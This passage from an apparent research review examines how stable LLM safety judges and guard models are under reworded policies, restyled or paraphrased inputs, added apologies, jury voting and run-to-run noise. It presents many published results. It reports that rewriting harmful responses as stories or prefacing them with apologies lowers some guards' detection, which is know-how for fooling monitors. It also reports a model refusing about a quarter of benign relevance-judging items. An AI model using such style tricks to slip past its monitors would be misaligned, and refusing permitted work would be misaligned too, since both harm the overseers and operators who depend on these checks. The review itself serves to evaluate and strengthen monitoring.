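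The published example of exception placement changes the clause's meaning as well as moving text. The original clause forbids sharing private information without authorization. The rewrite adds that sharing with authorization "is acceptable". Suppose a user authorizes an agent to send someone's private details to a stalker. The original clause doesn't cover this, so a reader would turn to the rule against enabling harm. In the rewrite, that rule conflicts with the clause that makes the sharing acceptable. The invented policy above avoids this conflict because "Rule 1 does not apply" leaves the other rules in force.

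Even an exact rearrangement might influence a human moderator. Someone who reads the exceptions first may start by looking for the user's approval, and may give more weight to an unclear message that could be read as approval. Weng and colleagues accept that the new position can make an obligation more noticeable, but reply that the order of clauses implies no priority and that a judge should apply the whole policy. That is a reasonable standard, but the annotators compared only the policies. No people judged the same trajectories under both layouts, so there is no human flip rate to compare with DeepSeek's 9.1 points.

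Some verdict flips are hard to justify under any reading of the policy. In one ASSEBench case, an agent paraphrased and republished material from a public health website, and the human label was "safe" under both strict and lenient standards. With the base policy, DeepSeek also answered "safe" in all three runs. After the exceptions were moved, it answered "unsafe" and cited the rule against sharing private or confidential information without authorization. That rule should not have applied in either layout, because the web page was public.

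### From a strict policy to a lenient one

To test whether judges respond to a real change, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six violations. The strict version used phrases such as "no exceptions" and told the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version covered only clear and significant violations and told it to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Their directional ratio is the share of flips that go the expected way, from "unsafe" to "safe". Each judge read 200 ASSEBench trajectories:

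| Judge | Verdicts flipped | Flipped on clear cases | Directional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 0.992 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 1.000 |

GPT-5.6-sol flipped 59.0 percent, all in the expected direction. The judges clearly respond to the policy, and they respond far more strongly to a change of threshold than to a rearrangement. The paper describes the two responses as having "comparable strength", which does not match its numbers.

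The column for clear cases suggests that the judges overreacted. ASSEBench has two human labels for each trajectory, one under strict and one under lenient standards, and a case is clear if the two agree. The human labels for these cases are therefore the same under both standards, but DeepSeek changed 68 percent of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient. Some of these flips may be justified, because the benchmark's standards differ from the policies that Weng and colleagues wrote. The directional ratio cannot identify the unjustified ones. A judge that flagged everything under the strict policy and nothing under the lenient one would score a perfect 1.0 despite greatly overreacting.

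### The Judge Card

Weng and colleagues propose that benchmark developers publish these results in a standard form, the Judge Card. It records the model's version and the audit date, the policies and test items, the temperature, the output format and rules for reading it, the repeat baseline, the results for each principle and the number of unreadable answers. The card also has a summary, the Policy Invariance Score:

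score = 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U),

with negative results set to zero. E is the average excess flip rate for the three equivalent rewrites, or zero if it is negative. R is the directional ratio. U is the share of all flips that are "unreasonable", meaning that they occur on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. For DeepSeek, E = 0.035, R = 1 and U = 0.43. The sum in brackets is 0.014 + 0 + 0.129 = 0.143, and the score is about 0.28, which falls in the lowest band, "Unreliable". GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, or "Moderate".

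Nearly all of DeepSeek's deduction comes from U, the share of a judge's flips that count as unreasonable. U is a poor measure of stability because it doesn't reflect how often the judge flips. A judge that flipped only once in the whole test, on a clear case under an equivalent rewrite, would have U = 1 and score zero. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips and a perfect directional ratio, but it scored 0.54 ("Fragile") solely because 31 percent of its flips counted as unreasonable.

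U also depends on the mix of test items. If flips were spread evenly across all the ASSEBench trajectories and the five rewrites, U would be 30 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, where half the cases were clear, and 40 percent for DeepSeek, where two thirds were. The reported values are 18 and 43 percent. Excluding the exception rewrites lowers the range across the four small judges from 18–43 percent to 15–34 percent but solves neither problem.

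On clear cases, the excess flip rate was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude and 3.7 for DeepSeek, close to their rates on ambiguous cases. Equivalent rewrites therefore changed verdicts on clear cases nearly as often as on ambiguous ones, contrary to the third principle.

The summary score is not very stable either. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 in the later repeat and reached 0.66 under the second policy. An operator would learn more from the separate entries on the card.

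### Definitions that conflict with training

Weng and colleagues changed how serious a violation had to be, while *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) changed what counted as harmful. It tested 13 judges, including three guards, on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The base definition covered five topics, such as self-harm and sexual content, and treated neutral information about most of them as safe. One variant made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of the five topics unsafe, including the question "Where can I find resources on self-harm?"

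The new definitions should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5 percent on average. Removing the base definition from the prompt barely affected their accuracy, so they probably relied on what they had learned in training. An operator whose policy resembles the developers' own could get good results from a judge that hardly uses the policy.

The judges could generally follow an unfamiliar rule. When Alloula and colleagues defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe, most judges correctly classified over 95 percent of a set of texts about sports and other subjects. The guards Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard did much worse. On the multilingual prompts, none of which were unsafe under this rule, the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya still got 15 to 45 percent wrong, continuing to flag harmful prompts that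 the rule permitted.

Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "Category 2" and "Category 1", and removing mentions of safety, more than doubled how often verdicts changed when the definition did. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the idea of safety had kept the judges applying the standard they learned in training. But the neutral prompt also changed the policy's layout. The safety prompt described low and high severity for each topic and stated separately that only high severity was unsafe. The neutral prompt assigned each case directly to a category, which saves the judge a step. A safety prompt with the same direct layout would have shown how much of the gain came from the labels.

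More changes did not always improve the verdicts. The neutral version had higher balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons across the modified definitions and datasets. But when the judges assessed chatbot replies in the multilingual set under the "any mention" definition, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4 to 49.4 percent, about the level of guessing.

These results are compatible with the large strict-to-lenient shifts. The lenient policy told judges which way to lean in doubtful cases, which they could do without changing their criteria for harm. Treating all sexual content as unsafe, or all mentions of self-harm as safe, requires them to set those criteria aside. The two experiments also used different judges and material, so this explanation is untested.

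Alloula and colleagues also reworded their whole prompt three times and found that most judges' accuracy stayed about the same, but they did not count how many verdicts flipped in this test.

### Guards that accept an operator's policy

DynaGuard-8B often failed to change its verdict when a rule was removed, even though it was trained to apply policies supplied by the operator. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) deleted only the rule that a harmful item violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard's verdict changed to "safe" in only 36 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for Qwen3-4B, a general model, and 82 percent for the same model when it reasoned before answering. However, an item may still break one of the remaining rules, in which case "unsafe" would be correct.

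Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7 percent to an average of 74.2 percent over three new orders. The accuracy of GuardReasoner-3B, another guard, rose from 60.7 to 67.1 percent. Depending on the model, 66 to 89 percent of verdicts were consistent across orders. These figures don't subtract the variation seen when the same prompt is repeated, so that variation may explain some of the inconsistency, but DynaGuard's 7.5-point drop in average accuracy is harder to explain that way.

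Training can target both faults. For *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 10,939 examples. In some, they reordered or renumbered the rules and kept the verdict's meaning the same. In others, they left the agent's actions alone but altered a permission, threshold or exception that could change the verdict. These examples keep the model from learning to ignore the policy. In a third group, they kept the policy and changed the agent's actions.

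AdaGuard, a 4-billion-parameter guard, reached 89.3 percent accuracy on its own test set, where DynaGuard-8B scored 64.1 percent. On DynaBench, the benchmark released with DynaGuard, AdaGuard scored 71.8 percent and DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1 percent. Because each guard did better than the other on the test set built by its own developers, these scores do not establish which one applies an unfamiliar policy more faithfully. They also do not measure how many verdicts change when an operator reorders the rules.

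## Rephrasing and restyling the text being judged

An operator can control the template, the label words and the policy, but not how users and chatbots write. The same advice may reach the classifier as a list, a story or a page of legal English. Rewriting a text to test the effect of style can also change its meaning, so the results depend on how well the researchers checked that the meaning stayed the same.

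### Lists, news reports and stories

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot responses from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. Three human annotators had judged half of them harmful and half harmless by majority vote. The researchers had Mistral Nemo, a general 12-billion-parameter model, rewrite each response three times, as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a literary narrative. They instructed it to change only the style and keep the information and keywords.

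Four judges labelled all the versions: ShieldGemma, Llama Guard, another guard model called WildGuard, and the HarmBench judge, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to grade responses for a safety benchmark. Each cell gives the miss rate and then the false alarm rate, in percent:

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 / 22 | 14 / 16 | 24 / 20 | 36 / 14 |
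| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 / 10 | 48 / 10 | 52 / 8 | 70 / 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4 / 12 | 2 / 12 | 4 / 16 | 2 / 18 |
| WildGuard | 2 / 12 | 2 / 10 | 2 / 10 | 12 / 6 |

Bullet points barely changed the miss rates, but stories raised three of the four. There are only 50 harmful responses, so HarmBench's 24-point rise means it missed 12 more. Eiras and colleagues left out error bars because they ran the judges at temperature 0, which removes variation between runs but not the uncertainty of a small sample. If HarmBench's 12 changes all went in the same direction, chance alone would produce that about once in 2,000 tries, so its rise is fairly secure. WildGuard's is not, because it went from one miss to six, and five changes would all go the same way by chance once in 16 tries.

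The three judges that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones, as if their thresholds had shifted towards "safe". Llama Guard shifted slightly the other way, so lowering every judge's threshold for narrative text would increase Llama Guard's false alarms.

Eiras and colleagues had people label the rewritten responses, and for each style the new labels matched the original ones in 99 or 100 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the correct verdict stayed the same, but a label of harmful or harmless cannot show whether a harmful response became less harmful. In the published example, a list of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes a story in which a soft-spoken stranger charms an employee into revealing a password. Someone could call both versions harmful and still think the list more useful to a wrongdoer.

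### Flip rates over a set of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, made several paraphrases of each response instead of one rewrite per style. They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1. They counted a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got a different label from the original.

The results are not comparable with flip rates for a single rewrite, such as those Weng and colleagues reported for policies, because more paraphrases give the verdict more chances to change. If each paraphrase had an independent 5 percent chance of changing the verdict, at least one paraphrase would change it for 23 percent of responses with five paraphrases and 40 percent with ten.

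Pinneri and Louizos divided the responses into three bands by the probability of "safe" that the guard gave the original. Fewer than 1 percent of the confidently safe responses (0.75 or above) flipped for any guard. Among the confidently unsafe ones (0.25 or below), 36 to 75 percent flipped, depending on the guard. In the ambiguous band between them, 24 to 83 percent flipped.

Surprisingly many confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped, which may be partly a statistical effect. If nearly all the responses were harmless, an original with a very low score would often be an outlier in its own set, and at least one paraphrase would probably score higher. Some bands may also have held few responses, since rates such as 50.00, 75.00 and 83.33 percent are typical of small denominators.

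Refusals written by people give cleaner evidence. Llama Guard 3 8B almost always passed the refusal "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" but occasionally rejected it outright. The sentence's score averaged 0.96 across the prompts, but for at least one prompt it was 0.98 lower than that of a standard refusal.

### Training on paraphrase sets

Pinneri and Louizos then used paraphrase sets to train the guards, without any human labels. The guard scores every paraphrase in a set, the program calculates one target score t from those scores, and training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce

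loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − t|,

where pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i and n is the number of paraphrases. The loss is zero when all the paraphrases score t.

The choice of target matters a great deal. With the mean as the target, the guards' scores moved towards "safe", and for some guards no response was still scored as confidently unsafe. Flip rates fell, but that alone doesn't show that the guards improved, because a guard that called every response safe would never flip. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, also fell.

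Pinneri and Louizos therefore propose a target that depends on the skew of the scores. The program converts each score to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), finds the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, and computes Bowley's skewness:

B = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

If B is clearly positive, a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, and the target is a low percentile, such as the 25th. If B is clearly negative, the target is a high percentile, such as the 75th. If the set is roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

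In an invented example, five versions of a text score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Their logits are −0.85, −0.62, −0.41, 1.39 and 2.94, so Q₁ = −0.62, Q₂ = −0.41, Q₃ = 1.39 and B = 0.79. The target is therefore the 25th percentile, 0.35, which trains the guard to flag all five versions. Using the mean, 0.56, would train it to pass all five, although it had flagged three of them.

The rule also works in reverse. For scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, B is −0.79 and the target is 0.65, so the guard learns to pass the two versions it had flagged. If the response was harmful, those were the only two correct verdicts. The method makes the guard's verdicts consistent across versions, but its loss doesn't measure whether they are correct.

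### How much the training helped

This table gives the flip rates, in percent, before and after training. The last two columns split the same responses at the decision threshold of 0.5.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe | All below 0.5 | All at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 → 22.2 | 83.3 → 60.8 | 0.3 → 0.6 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 |
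| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 → 7.3 | 76.9 → 46.3 | 0.8 → 1.0 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 → 0.0 | 23.6 → 15.8 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 → 9.0 | 48.6 → 36.2 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 → 5.3 | 50.0 → 42.5 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 → 3.0 | 51.4 → 16.2 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 |

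Pinneri and Louizos summarize each guard by its average rate across the three bands. For Llama Guard 3 8B, they report that this average fell from 44.5 to 24.7 percent after training, but the three post-training rates in their table average 27.8 percent. The average is a doubtful measure because a guard's scores can move between bands without changing any verdict. For example, temperature scaling cut the untrained ShieldGemma 9B's average from 29.8 to 1.1 percent, although it cannot change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

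The columns divided at 0.5 do not have this problem and show a smaller, more mixed benefit. After training, flips from "unsafe" fell for all six guards, but flips from "safe" rose for five. Suppose Llama Guard 3 8B labels 95 percent of an operator's traffic safe, both before and after training. At the rates in the table, the share of all responses that flip would rise from 3.5 to 4.0 percent. The operator might still prefer the trained guard, because its accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5 to 74.5 percent.

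Results were also mixed when Pinneri and Louizos tested paraphrases in unseen styles (Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk). Flips fell for every guard in the confidently unsafe band but rose for three in the confidently safe band, including from 18.9 to 26.9 percent for Granite Guardian 8B.

The quality of the paraphrases limits all these results. One small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the responses, paraphrased them and decided which paraphrases had kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested this filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64 percent of the pairs it accepted met the similarity threshold the two had chosen. The filter may do better on sentences that a model wrote as paraphrases, but some poor ones got through. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and its supposed paraphrase, "Prevent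 any unauthorized access", a score of 0.90, although the paraphrase lets authorized people in. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so the guard had become less responsive to a real difference in meaning.

### Reworded requests to newer guards

Tests of more recent guards have so far been narrower. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied 19 guards that check each action of an AI agent against the user's request. They rewrote the request in six ways, such as making it terse, making it elaborately polite, or adding typing errors, and left the agent's actions unchanged. As a control, they altered only the spacing.

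Rewording the request flipped at most 1.4 points more of the general-purpose models' verdicts than the spacing control did. For the four guards trained specifically to judge agents, it flipped 1.3 to 3.5 points more than the control. Translation had a larger effect. Putting the request in Swahili flipped 10.5 points more of the verdicts from ShieldAgent, one of the specialized guards.

These small effects do not contradict the results for stories and paraphrases, because the rewordings left the description of the judged action unchanged. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts under every rewording, but it also did so when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether. Its verdicts might still depend on how an agent describes its own action.

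### An apology before the answer

Chatbots usually apologize when they refuse a request, so an apology is a sign that a response is safe. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether judges favor a response that apologizes even when no refusal follows. Its 11 judges, from five model families, compared pairs of chatbot responses on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm and chose the safer one or declared a tie.

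In the tie test, each pair was a response and a copy with an apologetic sentence added at the start. The two were otherwise identical, so the right answer was a tie. The measure is the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost. For GPT-4 Turbo, it was 97 percent (98 in the abstract).

Nearly identical pairs exaggerate a weak preference. When the two texts are equally safe, even a slight leaning towards apologies can decide every comparison, so 97 percent shows that the preference is consistent but not that it is strong. To measure its strength, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took ordinary pairs from two different chatbots, added the apology to all of one chatbot's responses and recorded how far its win rate moved. They also swapped the order of the two responses. The table gives results for six of the judges:

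| Judge | Apology, tie test (%) | Apology, ordinary pairs (points) | Order, ordinary pairs (points) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 | 70% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

A positive figure for order means the judge favoured the response shown first. The largest shift from an apology in ordinary pairs was 15 points, which is far below 97 but enough to make the less safe of two similar chatbots look safer. Making responses longer without changing their meaning moved win rates by at most 2 points, so these judges were much more sensitive to the apology than to wordiness.

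A judge's rate of agreement with human annotators did not predict how much the apology would affect its verdicts. Command R Plus had one of the lowest agreement rates and was almost unaffected. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe responses in a test set begin with an apology, a judge can match the human labels by detecting apologies.

### What juries repaired

A jury is a group of judges that decides by majority vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant formed one jury from the larger model in each family and another from the smaller ones. The third combined Command R Plus, chosen for its resistance to the added features, with Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, chosen for their agreement with humans and their opposite order biases.

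This chosen jury was the most stable of the three, but apologies and order still affected it. It may have done better on order because its jurors' preferences could partly cancel. In the table, one juror favoured the second response by 16 points and the other two favoured the first by 18 and 13. On apologies, all three jurors leaned the same way in ordinary pairs, though Command R Plus did so only slightly, and a majority vote cannot cancel a shared preference. The researchers also picked the jurors using results from the same tests, so the jury might do less well on new material.

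Voting also did not improve much on the accuracy of the best single judge. The juries agreed with humans in 70 or 71 percent of cases, and Llama 3 70B alone reached 71 percent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much jurors' errors overlap, using nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, not to judge safety. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

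k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With k = 9 and r = 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no method of counting votes could have recovered the right answer on those items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) adds that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent when the judges share a prompt. A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

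### When style is evidence of harm

Whether a judge should respond to style depends on which harm the policy is meant to prevent. If the harm is that a reader learns how to do something, style itself should not affect the verdict. A story that keeps every step is as harmful as a list of those steps, while a story that omits a necessary step is less harmful.

In threats, insults and hate speech, tone can be part of the harm. In one paraphrase pair from Pinneri and Louizos, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" becomes "They should go back to their own country," and the score falls from 0.50 to 0.02. This flip may be correct, since a moderator could reasonably read the original as a statement about the law and the paraphrase as a hostile slogan.

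Tone is an unreliable guide even for hate speech. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of meme moderation, separates incivility, a matter of tone, from intolerance, a matter of content. A system that confuses the two risks blocking rude but legitimate disagreement and allowing politely worded hatred. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found the second problem in AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, which relied so heavily on slurs to detect hate that implicit hate easily got past it.

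An opening apology is different, because it only hints at the rest of the response. A judge can see the whole response, so an apology is no reason to pass it if the rest is harmful. The form of the task can mislead a judge in the same way. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes a model that faithfully translated unsafe content into Chinese without a warning, and suggests that some guards missed it because they treat translation as low-risk.

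Dialect should not count as evidence of whether a text is harmful. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English. If a classifier has learned this association, its false alarms fall mainly on people who write that way, and its overall false alarm rate can hide this.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated changes of tone from changes that add a claim. They placed fixed sentences before or after 600 otherwise unchanged chatbot replies. Sentences that only changed the tone flipped 2.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7 percent of Llama Guard 4's. Sentences that also made a new claim flipped 6.2 and 5.3 percent, respectively. Most of the other judges' verdicts barely changed. No addition flipped more than 1.2 percent of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts,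 which is less than the share that changed when it was rerun on identical input.

Under a general grading prompt, the worst addition flipped 19.9 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts. Under a shorter prompt, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable harmful content, it flipped 1.7 percent. The general prompt also included an instruction to judge content and not tone, so it is unclear which difference between the prompts mattered. An operator could try the shorter wording for a policy on dangerous instructions, but it would suit a harassment policy badly, because judging harassment requires attention to tone.

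## Separating the effect of wording from a judge's own noise

A judge can change its verdict even when it receives the same prompt again, as GPT-5.4-mini did in the policy tests by Weng and colleagues. If a study only counts flips after a rewording, its estimate of the wording's effect will include changes that would have happened anyway.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured both the effect of wording and the judge's own noise in 25 general-purpose judges. The judges rated summaries, checked facts, and chose between passages or chatbot responses. None of the benchmark's four tasks is safety moderation, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a safety classifier. The method still applies to one, because it needs only the classifier's verdicts. It is also relevant to the dispute over scoring. Hua and colleagues found little prompt sensitivity once a judge marked the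 answers, but using a judge helps only if the judge is itself stable.

### Four answers for every item

The benchmark has 880 items from public collections with human labels. The researchers wrote five instructions for each task and paired every item with two of them. For fact-checking, one pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". The judge answers each instruction twice, at temperature 0 where the provider allows it.

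These four answers give three quantities:

- Agreement across wordings is the share of items on which the verdict under instruction A matches the verdict under instruction B.
- Repeat agreement is the share on which two answers to the same instruction match, averaged over A and B.
- The difference is agreement across wordings minus repeat agreement. A negative difference means that the rewording cost some agreement, and its size is the loss.

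Agreement across wordings is one minus the flip rate, and repeat agreement is one minus the repeat baseline.

The method assumes that both instructions call for the same decision. An automatic check confirms that they allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question, but it can't confirm that a person would understand them the same way. The assumption seems safe for the pair about facts. It is less safe for the instructions for comparing chatbot responses, which variously describe the response to choose as "better", "stronger" or "of higher quality". A reader might give more weight to argument when looking for the stronger response, and part of the loss on that task would then be a reasonable reaction to a different question.

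### Why the expected difference is never positive

Suppose that, for one item, a judge gives label i with probability pᵢ under instruction A and qᵢ under instruction B, and that its answers are independent. Two answers to A match with probability Σ pᵢ², two answers to B with probability Σ qᵢ², and one answer to each with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ. The expected difference is therefore

Σ pᵢqᵢ − ½(Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ²) = −½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

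If the judge answers YES with probability 0.9 under A and 0.7 under B, then p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.7, 0.3):

- Across wordings, the answers match with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.
- On repeats, they match with probability 0.82 under A and 0.58 under B, an average of 0.70.
- The difference is 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04, and the formula gives the same result, −½(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.04.

The calculation needs repeats of both instructions. With repeats of A alone, the difference would be 0.66 − 0.82 = −0.16. With repeats of B alone, it would be 0.66 − 0.58 = +0.08, as if rewording the prompt had made the judge more consistent. Weng and colleagues repeated only their base policy, which may be another reason some of their excess flip rates were negative.

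Because the formula squares the gaps, the expected difference is zero only if the two instructions produce identical probabilities, which almost no two prompts do. A large enough sample would therefore show a loss greater than zero for nearly any pair of prompts, so we learn little about a judge from that result. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead test whether the average loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest effect they consider meaningful.

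With two labels, the loss on an item is the square of the change in the probability of either label. A shift of ten percentage points on every item gives an average loss of 0.01, which is below the threshold, while a complete reversal of one item in ten gives an average loss of 0.10.

### Noisy judges and the agent harness

Noise can hide an effect of wording. Suppose a judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but rewording the prompt reverses its verdict on 10 percent of items. Now suppose a fault in the set-up independently reverses each answer with a probability of 20 percent. Two answers to the same prompt then match if the fault reverses neither or both, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

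| | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Agreement across wordings | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The rewording affects the judge's underlying decisions exactly as before, but the measured loss of agreement falls by almost two thirds. When a judge's verdicts already vary between runs of the same prompt, its baseline agreement is lower, so rewording reduces it by less.

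The researchers had this problem in a pilot study, which they later discarded. They had wrongly set a decoding parameter, one of the settings that control how the model picks its next token. The error lowered repeat agreement enough to hide the entire effect of wording, though nothing in the output looked wrong. In the final study, their rule is to report but not interpret results for any combination of judge and task with repeat agreement below 0.90, which applies to 13 of the 100 combinations.

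The same thing happened when they ran a judge inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. A harness may choose settings such as the temperature itself, and the researchers had expected the extra noise to widen the gap between repeat agreement and agreement across wordings. Instead, repeat agreement fell faster, and the estimated loss was smaller than when they called the same judge directly. The fault in the invented example also lowers repeat agreement by 0.32 but agreement across wordings by only 0.26.

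Only one harness was tested, so others may behave differently. An operator who tests a monitor inside its harness and finds a small loss should check repeat agreement before concluding that the monitor is robust to rewording. Testing the model only through a direct call can miss noise that the harness adds in everyday use.

### Losses on the four tasks

The average losses cover only the judges with repeat agreement of at least 0.90 on the task:

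| Task | Possible answers | Judges included | Average loss | Clears 0.02 with judges grouped by vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | YES, NO | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Better of two chatbot responses | A, B | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| More relevant of two passages | A, B | 24 | 0.034 | No |

On coherence, judges gave about 18 fewer matching verdicts per 100 items when the instruction was reworded than when it was repeated. Coherence was the least stable task for 14 of the 16 judges that met the 0.90 limit on all four tasks.

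The last column depends on how the analysis treats related models. If it treats the 25 judges as independent, all four losses meet the threshold. But Alibaba trained seven of the judges, and models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so a single quirk could look like seven separate findings. When the analysis groups the judges by company, preference narrowly misses the threshold and relevance misses it by a wide margin. Only coherence would have met a threshold of 0.05.

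The factuality loss of 0.057 probably comes from large shifts on a small share of items. A judge whose probability of answering YES moved by 24 points on every item would have the same loss, but its repeat agreement would be at most 0.82, so the 0.90 rule would have excluded it.

The individual results are less reliable than the averages. In 36 of the 87 included combinations, the test was not sensitive enough to detect an effect of the size it measured, so it would be unwise to rank two judges by a small difference in their losses. The set of judges also includes no OpenAI models. The researchers planned to include two gpt-oss models but dropped both because the free service they used allowed too few tokens a day.

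### The effect of the five-point scale

Coherence was the only task with more than two possible answers, which gives a rewording more ways to change the verdict. If a judge rates a summary 4 under one instruction and 5 under another, the benchmark counts that as the same disagreement as a change from 1 to 5. Most of the changes were by a single point.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into one label and ratings of 1 to 3 into another. Averaged over the judges, this removed 58.6 percent of the coherence effect and left a loss of roughly 0.075. That is still the largest of the four losses, but about 1.3 times the factuality loss, down from three times before the merge.

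A two-label task can also hide changes. Suppose a rewording lowers a judge's probability of YES from 0.95 to 0.55. At temperature 0, the judge should answer YES both times, and the benchmark records perfect agreement. An operator who compares the probability with a threshold of 0.6 would see the verdict change. The small loss on relevance could therefore mean that judges are stable when choosing between two passages, or that the labels A and B are too coarse to show any instability.

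For a judge that rates harm from 1 to 5, an operator could likewise report the loss for both the full scale and the decision to block.

### Model size and the choice of judge

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that the larger models were not reliably more stable. Three models are enough to show that a bigger judge is not always more stable, though size may still help in other families.

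The choice of judge mattered. On coherence, the losses of the most and least sensitive judges differed by 0.270, more than the average loss. An earlier version of the work, which used three judges from a single vendor, found that the response format mattered more than the judge. With a wider range of models, the two mattered about equally.

Stability should not be the only basis for choosing a judge, because one that is consistently wrong, or that answers YES to everything, agrees perfectly with itself. The researchers measured how varied each judge's answers were, and none came close to always giving the same label. Finding a judge that gives varied but consistently wrong answers still requires human labels.

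### Refusals that resemble an effect of wording

One of the largest apparent losses came mostly from missing and unreadable answers. On the relevance items, which use passages about COVID-19, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a verdict in 583 of its 1,000 answers. It refused in 249, and the software could not read the other 168. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1 percent of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

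Sonnet's measured loss was 0.158, more than four times the average for the task. But the benchmark counts unreadable answers as disagreements, and 33 percent of Sonnet's answers were unreadable under one instruction and 12 percent under the other. Much of the loss may reflect how well each instruction got the model to answer with a single letter. Repeat agreement was also only 0.789, so the researchers did not interpret the result as an effect of wording.

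The calculation excludes refusals because a refusal gives no verdict to compare. But a rewording can affect whether the model answers, and the remaining items are then no longer a fair sample. Depending on how the missing comparisons would have turned out, Sonnet's agreement across wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746.

Safety judges are given far more alarming text than passages about COVID-19, so they could refuse more often. If the software counts refusals as formatting errors, the operator could spend time adjusting the answer instructions when the model had refused to judge the text. Counting Sonnet's refusals this way would have raised its apparent rate of formatting errors from 22.4 to 41.7 percent.

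### The withdrawn first version

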